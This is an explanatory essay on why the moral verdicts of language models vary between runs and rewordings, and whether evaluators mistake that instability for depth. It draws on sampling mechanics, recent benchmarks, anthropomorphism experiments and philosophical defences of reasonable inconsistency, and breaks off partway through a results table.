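# Why evaluators read instability as depth in the moral reasoning of AI models

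## Unstable verdicts, deep reasoning and the people who rate them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer moral questions. People ask them whether a lie was justified or who was at fault in a quarrel, and companies use them for work that calls for ethical judgment, such as deciding which posts to remove from a website. But a model may call an act permissible and then call it wrong when asked the same question again or given the same case in different words. *Instability* means a change in a model's moral verdict, or in its reasons, when nothing morally relevant in the question has changed.

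Researchers disagree about what instability reveals, and part of the disagreement is about evaluators. An evaluator is anyone who judges a model's moral reasoning, including paid raters, researchers reading transcripts, ordinary users, and other models that score answers automatically. Evaluators may mistake shifting, unpredictable answers for a sign of deep thought, or dismiss real reasoning as noise. Testing either hypothesis requires some idea of why the answers shift.

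### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This random draw is called sampling, and it is the usual reason ChatGPT can answer the same question in different ways, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines.

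A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model gives "permissible" a 70% probability and "wrong" 30% at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9, and raises the probability of "permissible" to about 84%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory the variation disappears.

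Thinking Machines notes that, in practice, commercial services still give varying answers at temperature 0. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues trace this to rounding. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Some evaluators cannot turn the temperature down at all. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, it must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation. Turning it down would not settle much anyway, because at temperature 0 the model in the example says "permissible" every time, and the evaluator never learns that it might have said "wrong" at a higher temperature.

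In practice, a verdict seldom depends on a single draw. Many current models write out their reasoning at length first, and each word changes the probabilities of everything after it. An early sentence about a patient's autonomy favours a different conclusion from one about her suffering. For such a model, the "70%" is the share of runs that end in "permissible", and the only way to find it is to run the prompt many times.

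### Four kinds of instability

| Kind | What happens | Where an evaluator can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal on repetition | The identical prompt produces opposite verdicts | Only across separate runs |
| Reversal on rewording | A new wording of the same case produces the opposite verdict | Across runs, or within a conversation if the user rephrases |
| Change of ethical framework | The answer argues from duty, then from consequences, then from character | Within one answer |
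| Mismatch between reasons and verdict | The reasons support a different verdict, or have no influence on the one given | An open contradiction shows within one answer; idle reasons show only across runs that vary the case |

A user can get an independent second answer from a model only by asking the question again in a new conversation. In the same chat, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it is continuing. The model may repeat that answer for consistency, or change it because the repeated question looks like a complaint.

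Repeating an identical prompt measures the *noise floor*, the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the prompt does not. Without it, the *flip rate*, the share of verdicts that reverse after a given change to the prompt, is hard to interpret. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) therefore ran each of 2,939 dilemmas from an internet forum three times unaltered before rewording any, and sampled 200 of them fifteen times. Trivial edits reversed verdicts about as often as repetition did, while retelling the story from another point of view reversed them about three times as often.

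Rewording is also difficult because someone has to decide that the new version is morally the same. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave models three prompts about the same scenario, all within a single school of ethics. They then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs. In the worst combination of school and scenario, 78% of pairs conflicted. But the prompts were framed to bring out slightly different moral tensions, and some of the conflict may be a fair response to those differences. The three models were also small, open and far weaker than the best of 2026.

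Readers may not notice when a model changes ethical framework partway through an answer, even though the change is visible in the text. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps, and had a scoring model divide 100 points among five ethical theories at each step. The leading theory changed between 55.4% and 57.7% of consecutive steps, and only about one answer in six kept the same leader throughout. Picking a theory at random each time would give a change in 80% of steps. The observed rate is weaker evidence of instability than it looks, because the leading theory typically held only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift could unseat it, and because the third step told the model to consider multiple perspectives. When three annotators rated the answers for coherence, the average was about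 81 out of 100 whether or not the leading theory changed. Huang and colleagues do not conclude that readers overlook switching, because a single overall score may have been too coarse to reflect it.

### Two transcripts of one case

Take a daughter who tells her dying father that his brother has forgiven him, which is false. A model calls the lie permissible in 70% of runs. Two independent runs disagree if the first says "permissible" and the second "wrong", or the other way round:

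$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

So 42% of evaluators who read a pair of transcripts will see a reversal, 49% will see "permissible" twice, and 9% will see "wrong" twice. That last group may well conclude that the model firmly holds a position it takes less than a third of the time.

Someone in the 42% has read two well-written transcripts, one about mercy and how little time is left, the other about a man being owed the truth about his own life. They might conclude that the model feels the pull of both sides of a hard case. That would be a natural guess about a friend who gave the first answer on Monday and the second on Tuesday, because the friend would remember Monday. But the model's second run had no access to the first, so the two considerations were never weighed against each other unless that happened within one of the transcripts. A model that wrote "permissible, but it's close,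 perhaps 70–30" on every run would convey the same uncertainty without any instability.

The split alone doesn't show that the model picks its verdicts at random, because it measures only how often each verdict comes up, not why. An evaluator could test why by changing the case so that the father explicitly asks his daughter to tell him the truth even if it hurts. If "permissible" then falls from 70% of runs to 10%, the model's verdicts are noisy but respond to something that matters. If it stays at 70%, what the model said about honesty had little to do with the outcome. Two transcripts aren't enough to separate these possibilities, but twenty runs of each version would do so easily.

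### What depth means

*Depth* is sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a case, with stated reasons that actually determine the verdict. It is close to what several researchers call moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere contrast this with moral performance, which requires only acceptable outputs. In their example, reported by UAB Reporter (2026), lying to a spouse becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the related "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

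Under this definition, an evaluator can check for depth in three ways. Changing a relevant feature should change the verdict, or at least the reasons, while changing an irrelevant one should affect neither. Removing the fact on which a stated reason rests should weaken the verdict that the reason supported, although a verdict with two sufficient reasons can rightly survive the loss of one.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial of the check with irrelevant features in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They wrote 1,000 cases, padded them with emotional stories, stray details or unrelated chat, and asked eight recent models to list what mattered morally. The lists often changed in length but mostly kept the same content. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, lists from the clean and padded versions of a case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared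 with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. This is good evidence that such models do not merely react to surface clutter. But the trial covers only the features a model names, and a model could name the same features every time while changing its verdict. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues add that a model producing the same generic list for every case would pass perfectly.

Depth is easy to confuse with much more visible qualities, such as fluency. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that a model can produce plausible ethical justifications without following any coherent set of principles.

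Length is another unreliable sign of depth. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write scoring guides for moral dilemmas and compared these with guides by philosophers. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, and the far stronger Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%. Almost any model, then, can supply a long list of considerations. In free-form answers to the same dilemmas, the two models scored 53.5% and 70.9%. A short answer may leave out much that the model could have named, so brevity is poor evidence of shallow reasoning.

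Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured hedging and confidence in the explanations separately from the verdicts, by counting words such as "perhaps" and "clearly". Retelling a dilemma in the third person made the explanations sound more confident but the verdicts less stable. They also had annotators separate "strong" re-checking, which could have changed the answer, from "weak" re-checking, which only sounded doubtful. QwQ-32B re-checked itself in 63% of its reasoning traces, often with a "but wait", and had the least stable verdicts of the four reasoning models they tested. Part of the link between re-checking and instability probably comes from the dilemmas themselves, since different models tended to re-check on the same ones, presumably the hard ones.

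### Who rates moral reasoning, and how

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) gives the broadest picture of current practice, surveying 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one score the models' verdicts. Three quarters compare those verdicts with a reference answer, usually people's judgments, although reasonable people disagree on many moral questions. Twenty-eight papers (41%) test consistency across similar cases or repeated queries. Twenty-seven (39%) rate the quality of the reasoning, nearly always using human judges, either experts or crowd-workers.

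Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to the cases used in the studies. Nearly every paper gives the model a tidy story in which the experimenter has already picked out the relevant features. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. An even more important gap for judging depth is that none of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's justifications were the actual basis for its verdicts. A rater in one of these studies could say that the reasons were good, but nobody had tested whether those reasons made a difference to the verdict.

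*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which members of the public, 590 in one and 586 in the other, compared pairs of answers to short moral cases online. For each pair, they chose which answer better identified the relevant features, weighed them, attached reasons to them, reached a clear conclusion and spotted missing information. On familiar published cases, models from 2024 and early 2025 did as well as or better than selected human answers. On new cases where the relevant features were hidden among other details, three of the six models did worse than people at finding those features.

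Kilov, Hendy and colleagues generated five answers per model and case but showed raters only the first, so no participant in either experiment could have seen a model reverse its verdict when asked again. The researchers found the five answers "largely self-similar" by an automatic measure of textual similarity, but this does not rule out reversals, because two answers can share most of their content and still reach opposite verdicts. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately. On average, 72% to 73% sided with the majority on a given comparison. Random choices would have produced an average of a little over 60%, because one option always ends up ahead. The researchers warn that differences in style may have swayed the choices.

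Experts usually enter at one remove. For MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with marking guides, philosophers wrote between 10 and 30 criteria per case, and a *model judge*, a language model used as a scorer, decides yes or no whether an answer meets each one. Zhu and Lazar argue that the guides are partly to blame for models' mediocre marks: 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and rewriting them raised scores by 18.4 points on average. Model judges face a further objection from Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, who liken their use in this field to letting students mark each other's homework, since the judge needs the very sensitivity under test. (Lazar is a co-author of all four of these works, the pessimistic and the optimistic alike, so they are not independent voices.)

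Ordinary users also rate models, mostly informally and often favourably. May told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other humans, and even to that of the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated a model's moral evaluations higher in quality than those written by humans. The researchers suggest that the model's justifications may have been more impartial and nuanced. Raters were judging the text in front of them, and a model with any of the four kinds of instability can still produce nuanced text.

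There are three competing views of what evaluators see when a model's verdicts vary. One is that they mistake unpredictability for thought, imagining a mind behind the model's answers because they cannot predict them, and so credit the model with more understanding than its behaviour supports.

Another possibility is that some inconsistency is good moral reasoning. Careful people see reasons for more than one verdict in hard cases, and a reasoner who revises a verdict or draws on several principles may respond to such cases better than one who never wavers.

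The last explanation is that the test causes the instability. Forced choices, the order of instructions and small changes in wording can all shift a verdict, so a reversal may reflect how the experimenter asked more than any failure or subtlety in the model's reasoning.

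## The view that unpredictability is mistaken for thought

People are more likely to see a mind in something when they cannot predict what it will do. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz et al., 2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds perfectly to the driver but less so once it starts to lurch or stall. If evaluators react to language models in the same way, a model whose moral verdicts shift may seem more thoughtful to them than one whose verdicts stay the same, even when the shifts are random.

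### How a reversal could suggest a mind

Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same question twice, about a daughter who lies to her dying father, and the model answers "permissible" and then "wrong". Since the question didn't change, she wants to know what else explains the difference, especially if she has to rely on the model's advice or tell other people whether they can. The true explanation may be a weighted random draw. But people know a great deal about how minds change, so they don't usually explain a change of opinion that way.

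Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests why people so readily explain behavior by assuming a mind behind it. People reason about unfamiliar things by analogy with familiar ones, and they are most familiar with themselves. Knowing what an agent wants also helps them predict what it will do next, and seeing intentions behind scattered events can connect those events into a pattern. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people a film of moving geometric shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama, with motives and feelings. Heider argued that the movements alone were "a chaos of juxtaposed items" and that viewers made them into a story by attributing motives to the shapes.

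Once the evaluator assumes a mind, she can find a reason for each oddity. She can say the model was thinking of mercy the first time and of the father's right to the truth the second. Heider and Simmel's viewers had to invent such reasons, but a language model includes plausible ones in every answer. If the verdict had stayed the same, she could have called that conviction. Her explanation is hard to give up because it fits any sequence of verdicts.

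Treating something as human also makes people feel that they understand it. In *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. They then felt that they understood the humanised ones better and could better predict them. The researchers measured this feeling, not the accuracy of the predictions, and Waytz says it is unclear whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or only an illusion of it. So an evaluator's feeling that she has begun to understand an erratic model is poor evidence that the model makes sense.

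The evaluator still has to go from believing that the model has a mind to believing that it reasons well about morality. Most of the psychological research concerns the steps before this one.

### The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human mental states to something that is not human. The philosopher David Hume thought that people did this to everything. Waytz objects that they do it much more in some circumstances than in others, and Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, propose three factors to explain when. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about humans, which matters more when it comes to mind easily and seems to apply well. *Effectance motivation*, a term that goes back to the psychologist Robert White in 1959, is people's wish to understand, predict and control their surroundings. *Sociality motivation* is the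 desire for company, which is strongest in people who lack it.

Unpredictability leads people to see a mind in an object through effectance motivation, which here means their wish to predict what the object will do. Erratic behavior frustrates that wish and leaves people with more to explain than expected behavior does. They can try to satisfy the wish by attributing the behavior to a mind.

If this is right, some evaluators should be more prone to the error than others. A paid rater working through a batch of transcripts may not care what the model does next, but a user about to act on its advice does, as does a researcher who forecasts its behaviour. The theory is about people, so it gives no direct reason to expect the same error from model judges. They might have learned it from human writing, but that would need separate evidence.

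Language models are also an odd case for the theory because their fluent sentences, often in the first person, remind people of humans before the models do anything unpredictable. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish these designed resemblances from the observer's inference that a machine has human qualities. On their account, the design shapes the observer's first impression, and the machine's behaviour then strengthens or weakens it. Unpredictability might therefore add very little to a chatbot that already seems human. To support the view, researchers would have to show that people see more of a mind in an erratic model than in a steady one that writes equally well.

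### Computers, gadgets and robots

Waytz and colleagues tested the link between unpredictability and anthropomorphism in five studies. In one, they asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and to what extent they thought the computers had minds. People whose computers malfunctioned more often attributed more mind to them. This is only a correlation, and someone who already thinks of a computer as wilful may remember its failures better.

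In each of three other studies, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that operated unpredictably than to those that operated predictably. Participants judged the gadgets from written descriptions, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. Most evaluators of language models also judge from text, but they read the model's own output rather than a description of its behavior.

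It is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether people believe a gadget has a mind or are speaking figuratively, as many do when they say their laptop hates them. The researchers therefore also used brain imaging, and found that unpredictable items produced more activity in regions that are active when people think about mental states. This makes it less likely that people were only speaking figuratively, though it does not prove that anyone believed a gadget had a mind.

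The remaining study is probably the most informative for evaluators. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, money for predicting its behaviour. Those participants anthropomorphised the robot more, although the researchers had varied only the incentive to predict, not the robot's behaviour. This is awkward for AI research because the people with the strongest professional reasons to predict a model may be especially ready to see a mind in it. But they also know more about how models work, and Phillips and de Visser expect that familiarity with a machine's workings may restrain such attributions over time.

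The three researchers who proposed the theory also worked on these five studies, so results from other groups are useful. Waytz describes an experiment by Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), who led some participants to expect a meeting with a robot. Those who expected an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than those who expected a predictable one or no meeting, and were also more willing to accept it. But because people who expected no meeting anthropomorphised the robot less, the result may not apply to raters of saved transcripts, who will never have to deal with the model.

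People also seem less likely to attribute intentions to things they control. In a study by Barrett and Johnson (2003), people described marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who operated the magnet rarely credited the marbles with intentions, while those who did not operate it were significantly more likely to do so. An evaluator who can make a model's verdicts more consistent by lowering its temperature is in much the same position as the people who operated the magnet, but most chatbot users have no such control.

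One difficulty with several of these findings is that unpredictable machines, such as a computer that keeps crashing, are often annoying too. In Morewedge's (2009) money games, participants who lost money or got an unfair share were more likely to think they were playing against an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Bad outcomes may therefore make people look for a mind even without much unpredictability.

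### Triangles that moved at random

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, studied harmless random behaviour, beginning with people's experience of their own actions. In an online experiment, 249 people pressed P or Q 100 times, as prompted. The prompts strictly alternated for one group and were randomly chosen by a computer for the other. Nobody could choose which key to press, but the random group felt that they had chosen more freely, averaging 3.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.41 for the alternating group. Participants' beliefs about free will made no significant difference.

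The second experiment bears more directly on evaluators because it concerned other agents. Ebert and Wegner asked people to imagine that scientists had discovered life on another planet, and showed them videos of two "aliens", each a coloured triangle. Each triangle performed seven rounds of nine actions: three moves forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests. One repeated the same sequence every round. The other performed the same nine actions in a newly shuffled order each round, so the triangles differed only in the order of their actions.

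A viewer who called the shuffled triangle freer was not clearly making a mistake, because for all she knew it was. So the researchers ran a second version with a white path on the ground. They told viewers that the aliens could travel only on the path, and the path showed in advance everywhere that the triangle would go. Viewers understood this restriction equally well for both triangles. In Ebert and Wegner's view, neither triangle was now any freer than the other. (This isn't quite airtight, since the path showed where the triangle would go but not when it would turn or rest.)

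After exclusions, the first version had 271 participants and the second 91. The averages below, on five-point scales, come from the first triangle each person saw. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the repeating triangle.

| Rating | Repeating, no path | Shuffled, no path | Repeating, path | Shuffled, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice (ten items) | 2.76 | 3.36* | 2.67 | 3.26* |
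| Consciously deciding | 2.53 | 3.25* | 2.33 | 3.25* |
| Thoughtful about its behaviour | 2.70 | 3.21* | 2.45 | 3.36* |
| Conscious | 3.14 | 3.33 | 2.95 | 3.47* |
| Intelligent | 2.56 | 2.71 | 2.41 | 2.87 |
| Competent | 2.77 | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.83 |
| Responsible for any harm | 2.82 | 3.24* | 3.00 | 3.03 |

Ratings of "free choice" may have risen partly because participants read the questions literally. One question was whether the alien could have acted differently, and Ebert and Wegner accept that in a narrow sense this is true of anyone whose behaviour depends on a coin toss. But ratings of conscious decision and thought also rose, and a coin toss involves neither.

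Ebert and Wegner call their effects modest. One way to see the size is to divide the difference between the two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. For free choice in the first version, this gives

$$d = \frac{3.36 - 2.76}{0.835} \approx 0.72$$

If the ratings follow bell curves and we pick one viewer of each triangle at random, the viewer of the shuffled triangle would give the higher rating for freedom about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For thoughtfulness, the figure is about 63% in the first version ($d$ ≈ 0.46) and 71% in the second ($d$ ≈ 0.78). These tendencies are noticeable, but many individual viewers would show no sign of them.

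Thoughtfulness was the only one of the eleven characteristics on the questionnaire for which ratings rose significantly in both versions. Competence ratings barely changed. Intelligence ratings rose slightly in both versions and narrowly missed significance in the second (p = 0.056), so a larger sample might have shown a small effect. Viewers also rated the shuffled triangle as significantly more conscious, more human and more likely to have a soul in the second version, but not in the first. With eleven characteristics, one or two might differ by chance.

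This partly supports the view, because "thoughtful" is close to what people mean when they call a moral answer deep. It is much less clear that viewers thought the shuffled triangle was any good at thinking. Depth is partly a kind of competence, an ability to pick out and respond to what matters morally. An evaluator could conclude from a model's reversals that it had thought hard and still believe that it had thought badly.

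### What happens with real robots

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, criticised earlier work on the subject for relying on questionnaires, a pet dog and a picture of a robot with some text. They had people play a game with real robots built from LEGO. Each player guided a robot around four checkpoints with spoken commands, then told it to shoot balls at a target. A hidden operator controlled the robot's responses. The unpredictable robots got 30% of commands wrong, at randomly chosen moments. Some corrected themselves at once and apologised, while others did not. The predictable robots either obeyed every command or always got the same one wrong.

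Players rated the unpredictable robots as somewhat more humanlike, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The analysis included only 23 people, and Mubin and Bartneck put its statistical power at 44%, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. They also reported no effect of predictability on perceived intelligence. This fits the triangle results, where randomness affected ratings of thoughtfulness much more than ratings of competence.

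The clearer result was that an unpredictable robot made players impatient. After each round, Mubin and Bartneck asked players to help calibrate the robot's hearing by comparing pairs of tones, a tedious task that would continue for as long as they kept hearing a difference. Players who had worked with an unpredictable robot gave up sooner. They also left less time between commands during the game, which Mubin and Bartneck took as another sign of impatience. They attribute this to the robot's role, since players wanted it to follow orders and every error slowed them down. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that people enjoyed unpredictability in a competitive game or in Sony's robot dog Aibo.

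Evaluators of moral reasoning also want different things from a model. Someone deciding what to tell her father wants an answer she can rely on, so a reversal may just irritate her. A researcher who reads transcripts out of interest loses nothing when the verdict changes and may be charmed by it. If the role matters as much as Mubin and Bartneck suggest, readers with no practical stake should mistake unpredictability for thought more often. The payment study suggests the opposite, since people with money at stake in their predictions saw more of a mind. Perhaps both are right, because a stake in predicting the robot makes people look for a mind, while a stake in its obedience makes them annoyed when it errs. None of these experiments tested the two kinds of stake separately.

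*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) gives another reason for caution about applying results from screens to real encounters. In two online experiments, a robot's introduction and its social behavior each affected how much mind people saw in it. When the researchers combined the two in a real-world experiment, neither effect appeared. The study did not vary unpredictability, but it shows how fragile ratings of a machine's mind can be. For language models, the online results may be more relevant, because evaluators nearly always meet a model on a screen.

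### From triangles to moral verdicts

Ebert and Wegner say that randomness makes an action look free only if the action makes sense in its context, or if an observer can at least make sense of it afterwards. They add that this condition holds whenever a person chooses between two similarly desirable options.

In a hard moral dilemma, such as whether to tell a dying father the truth or spare him, there are good arguments on both sides, so a fluent defence of whichever verdict the model happens to reach will sound sensible. A model that approved of torturing a child for fun in 30% of runs would look broken rather than deep. The view therefore predicts that evaluators will mistake unpredictability for thought mainly in cases where thoughtful people disagree. A change of verdict is also most likely to be reasonable in those cases, which makes it hard to tell whether an evaluator who sees depth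 there is mistaken.

A bigger problem is that the experiments compared random movement only with repetition. The shuffled triangle looked more thoughtful than one stuck in a loop, but Ebert and Wegner deliberately gave neither triangle a visible goal, so viewers never saw one move for a reason, such as going around an obstacle. A language model with stable moral verdicts is unlike the looping triangle because it words its answer differently each time and changes its verdict when the facts of the case change. People may find random behaviour more thoughtful than rote repetition and still find reasoned behaviour more thoughtful than either. To support the view, an experiment would have to show that random behaviour can seem as thoughtful as reasoned behaviour, which these experiments didn't test.

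The evaluator also has to notice the unpredictability. Viewers of the shuffled triangle watched 63 actions and still rated its unpredictability at only 3.02 out of 5, or 2.72 when they could see the path. An evaluator who reads one or two answers to each question sees at most one reversal. A long answer that keeps changing direction might seem unpredictable on its own, but it is a different stimulus from a reversed verdict and could have a different effect.

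Inconsistency could also lead evaluators to doubt that a model has a mind. According to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, people who attribute goals and intentions to something then expect it to be rational, predictable and consistent. Dennett suggested predicting what a complicated thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. This method fails on a model that picks verdicts at random. An evaluator who at first thought the model had a mind might abandon that view after repeated reversals, or might decide that the mind was confused.

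An evaluator might also explain the inconsistency away. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* notes that anthropomorphising something makes it seem more predictable, so the influence may run in both directions. In that case, a reversal would lead the evaluator to assume the model has a mind, and that assumption would make later reversals seem less strange. Whether she explains the reversals away probably depends on how many she sees and how easily she can reconcile them. The existing experiments mostly compare an unpredictable thing with a predictable one, and do not track how an observer's opinion changes as the surprises add up.

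Stereotypes about machines offer another, simpler explanation of why instability can look like depth. In their survey of concepts, Phillips and de Visser list rigidity, regularity and uniformity among the traits people consider typical of machines, and openness, agency and depth among those considered typical of humans. ("Depth" here is a broad human trait, not skill in moral reasoning.) An evaluator who expects a computer to give the same answer every time may be impressed when it doesn't, even without feeling a need to explain or control it. This would produce the same error as effectance motivation, and the effect should fade as people get used to chatbots that vary their answers. Most of the experiments date from before such chatbots were common.

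None of the experiments in this section varied the stability of a model's moral answers and measured how deep readers found them. We have not checked whether anyone has run such an experiment elsewhere. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel came closer than the robot studies by using a counsellor whose answers were random, but a direct test would need both random answers and real ones. The large public trials by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues used real moral answers but never showed raters a model reversing its answer between runs.

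## The view that some inconsistency is good moral reasoning

An evaluator who sees depth in a model's varying answers may be right. A doctor who tells one patient a diagnosis bluntly and another gently is being honest with both, and a person who drops a moral opinion after hearing a good argument has reasoned better than one who clings to it. If models vary their verdicts for reasons like these, a critic who counts every variation as a fault misreads them.

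In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues challenge the common assumption that models should be morally consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that breaking each one is sometimes both justified and desirable. They still treat consistency as a *defeasible* norm, meaning that it holds unless there is a good enough reason to depart from it. They require a model that departs from it to have a moral or contextual reason that others can recognise, and to make that reason transparent.

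Suppose a model advises one user to report a colleague's mistake and another to speak to the colleague privately first. It meets both conditions if it explains that the second mistake harmed nobody and was easy to fix. If it gives the two verdicts without mentioning any difference, it fails the transparency condition even if a good reason exists, because a user cannot tell whether there is an unstated reason.

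Stenseke and colleagues call recent benchmarks misguided and potentially counterproductive because they treat moral consistency as an unqualified good. The logic tests by Nokhiz and colleagues show how this could matter. In one scenario, a model reasoning as a utilitarian called it a strict obligation to share resources equally among an organisation's branches. Given a different prompt, it said the benefits might justify favouring the busy branches. The logic check recorded a contradiction, although the researchers note that the models were adjusting to shifting signals about utility. A utilitarian ought to change her recommendation when the benefits change. The error was arguably in the first answer, because equal shares are not a strict obligation if large enough benefits could outweigh them.

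Training a model to score well on such a benchmark might remove good exceptions along with bad ones. Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, a blog post about people, calls a similar mistake "false consistency". Someone with conflicting desires or beliefs suppresses all but one of them to be consistent, and so loses the use of intuitions she cannot yet put into words. But this defence of inconsistency is hard to extend to models, because a reason that nobody can put into words cannot be transparent.

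### Where philosophers expect verdicts to vary

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth" and that lies do not fit into it. Queloz (2025) explains that this encourages optimism about AI because a model trained on partly inconsistent data could use the connections to work out what is true. He treats normative subjects, including ethics, as a challenge to this idea. If moral truths do not fit together so neatly, a model that has removed every conflict between them may have lost part of the truth.

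The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further. He defends *particularism*, the view that good moral judgment doesn't depend on moral principles, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. If you lend me a book, I normally have a reason to return it to you. If I then discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy says, I have no reason at all to return it to you. People's enjoyment usually counts in favour of an event, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public execution may count against holding one.

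Opponents reply that these cases only show that the principles need more careful wording, such as "return things to their rightful owners". The dispute matters less to an evaluator than it seems, because on either view a model can treat the same fact as a reason for an act on Monday and against it on Tuesday without contradicting itself, provided that something else about the case has changed. Particularists do not generally hold that two identical cases could deserve different verdicts.

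Moral uncertainty gives a different reason for verdicts to change. A person may know all the facts of a case and still not know which moral view is right. One common proposal is that she should weight each view's assessment of an act by how likely she thinks the view is to be correct:

$$E(a) = \sum_i p_i \, v_i(a)$$

Here $p_i$ is her confidence in view $i$, and $v_i(a)$ is how good act $a$ is according to that view. Take the daughter who is thinking of lying to her dying father. Suppose she is 70% confident in a view on which the lie is better by 1 unit, and 30% confident in a view on which the truth is better by 2. The lie scores 0.7 and the truth 0.6, so she should lie. If her father then asks her to be honest even if it hurts, the second view might make the truth better by 3 units. The truth now scores 0.9, and she should tell it. Her confidence in the two views has not changed, but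 her verdict has, for a good reason. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare units across moral views in this way.)

The formula gives the same answer every time for the same case, however, so it does not justify a model that expresses 70% confidence by answering "permissible" in 70% of runs. If "permissible" is the right answer to 70% of such questions, a model that always says so is right 70% of the time. A model that says it at random in 70% of runs is right only 58% of the time:

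$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Ties are an exception, because a model can recommend either of two equally good options. A coin toss may be the fairest way to choose between two people with equal claims. But a transparent model would say that either option will do.

In *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with John Rawls, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her principles and background theories, and revises any of them until they fit together. She may give up a judgment because it conflicts with a principle she trusts, or give up the principle because it has an appalling consequence. On this account, someone who never revises a verdict is probably not reasoning very carefully.

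But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that nobody can reach coherence by this method while making incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances. When a person revises a judgment, the new one replaces the old, and she ought to change her mind about similar cases too, but two separate runs of a model do not revise each other. A model could revise its view within a single answer by stating a principle, finding a counterexample and changing the principle, and an evaluator may be right to admire that.

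### Steadiness without better judgment

Consistent answers can also reflect poor moral reasoning. A model that answered "wrong" to every moral question would never contradict itself. *SaGE* (2024), an early benchmark that compared models' answers to rewordings of the same moral question, found that consistency and accuracy were not directly related.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show how consistency and validity can diverge in a single model. They hoped to improve the moral judgment of Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that, as encoded, each dilemma let the character fulfil either of two duties but not both. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight competing answers that argued from an assigned ethical framework, such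 as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred.

The researchers tested the model before and after on moral questions from outside the training set:

| What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses when the two options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
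| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

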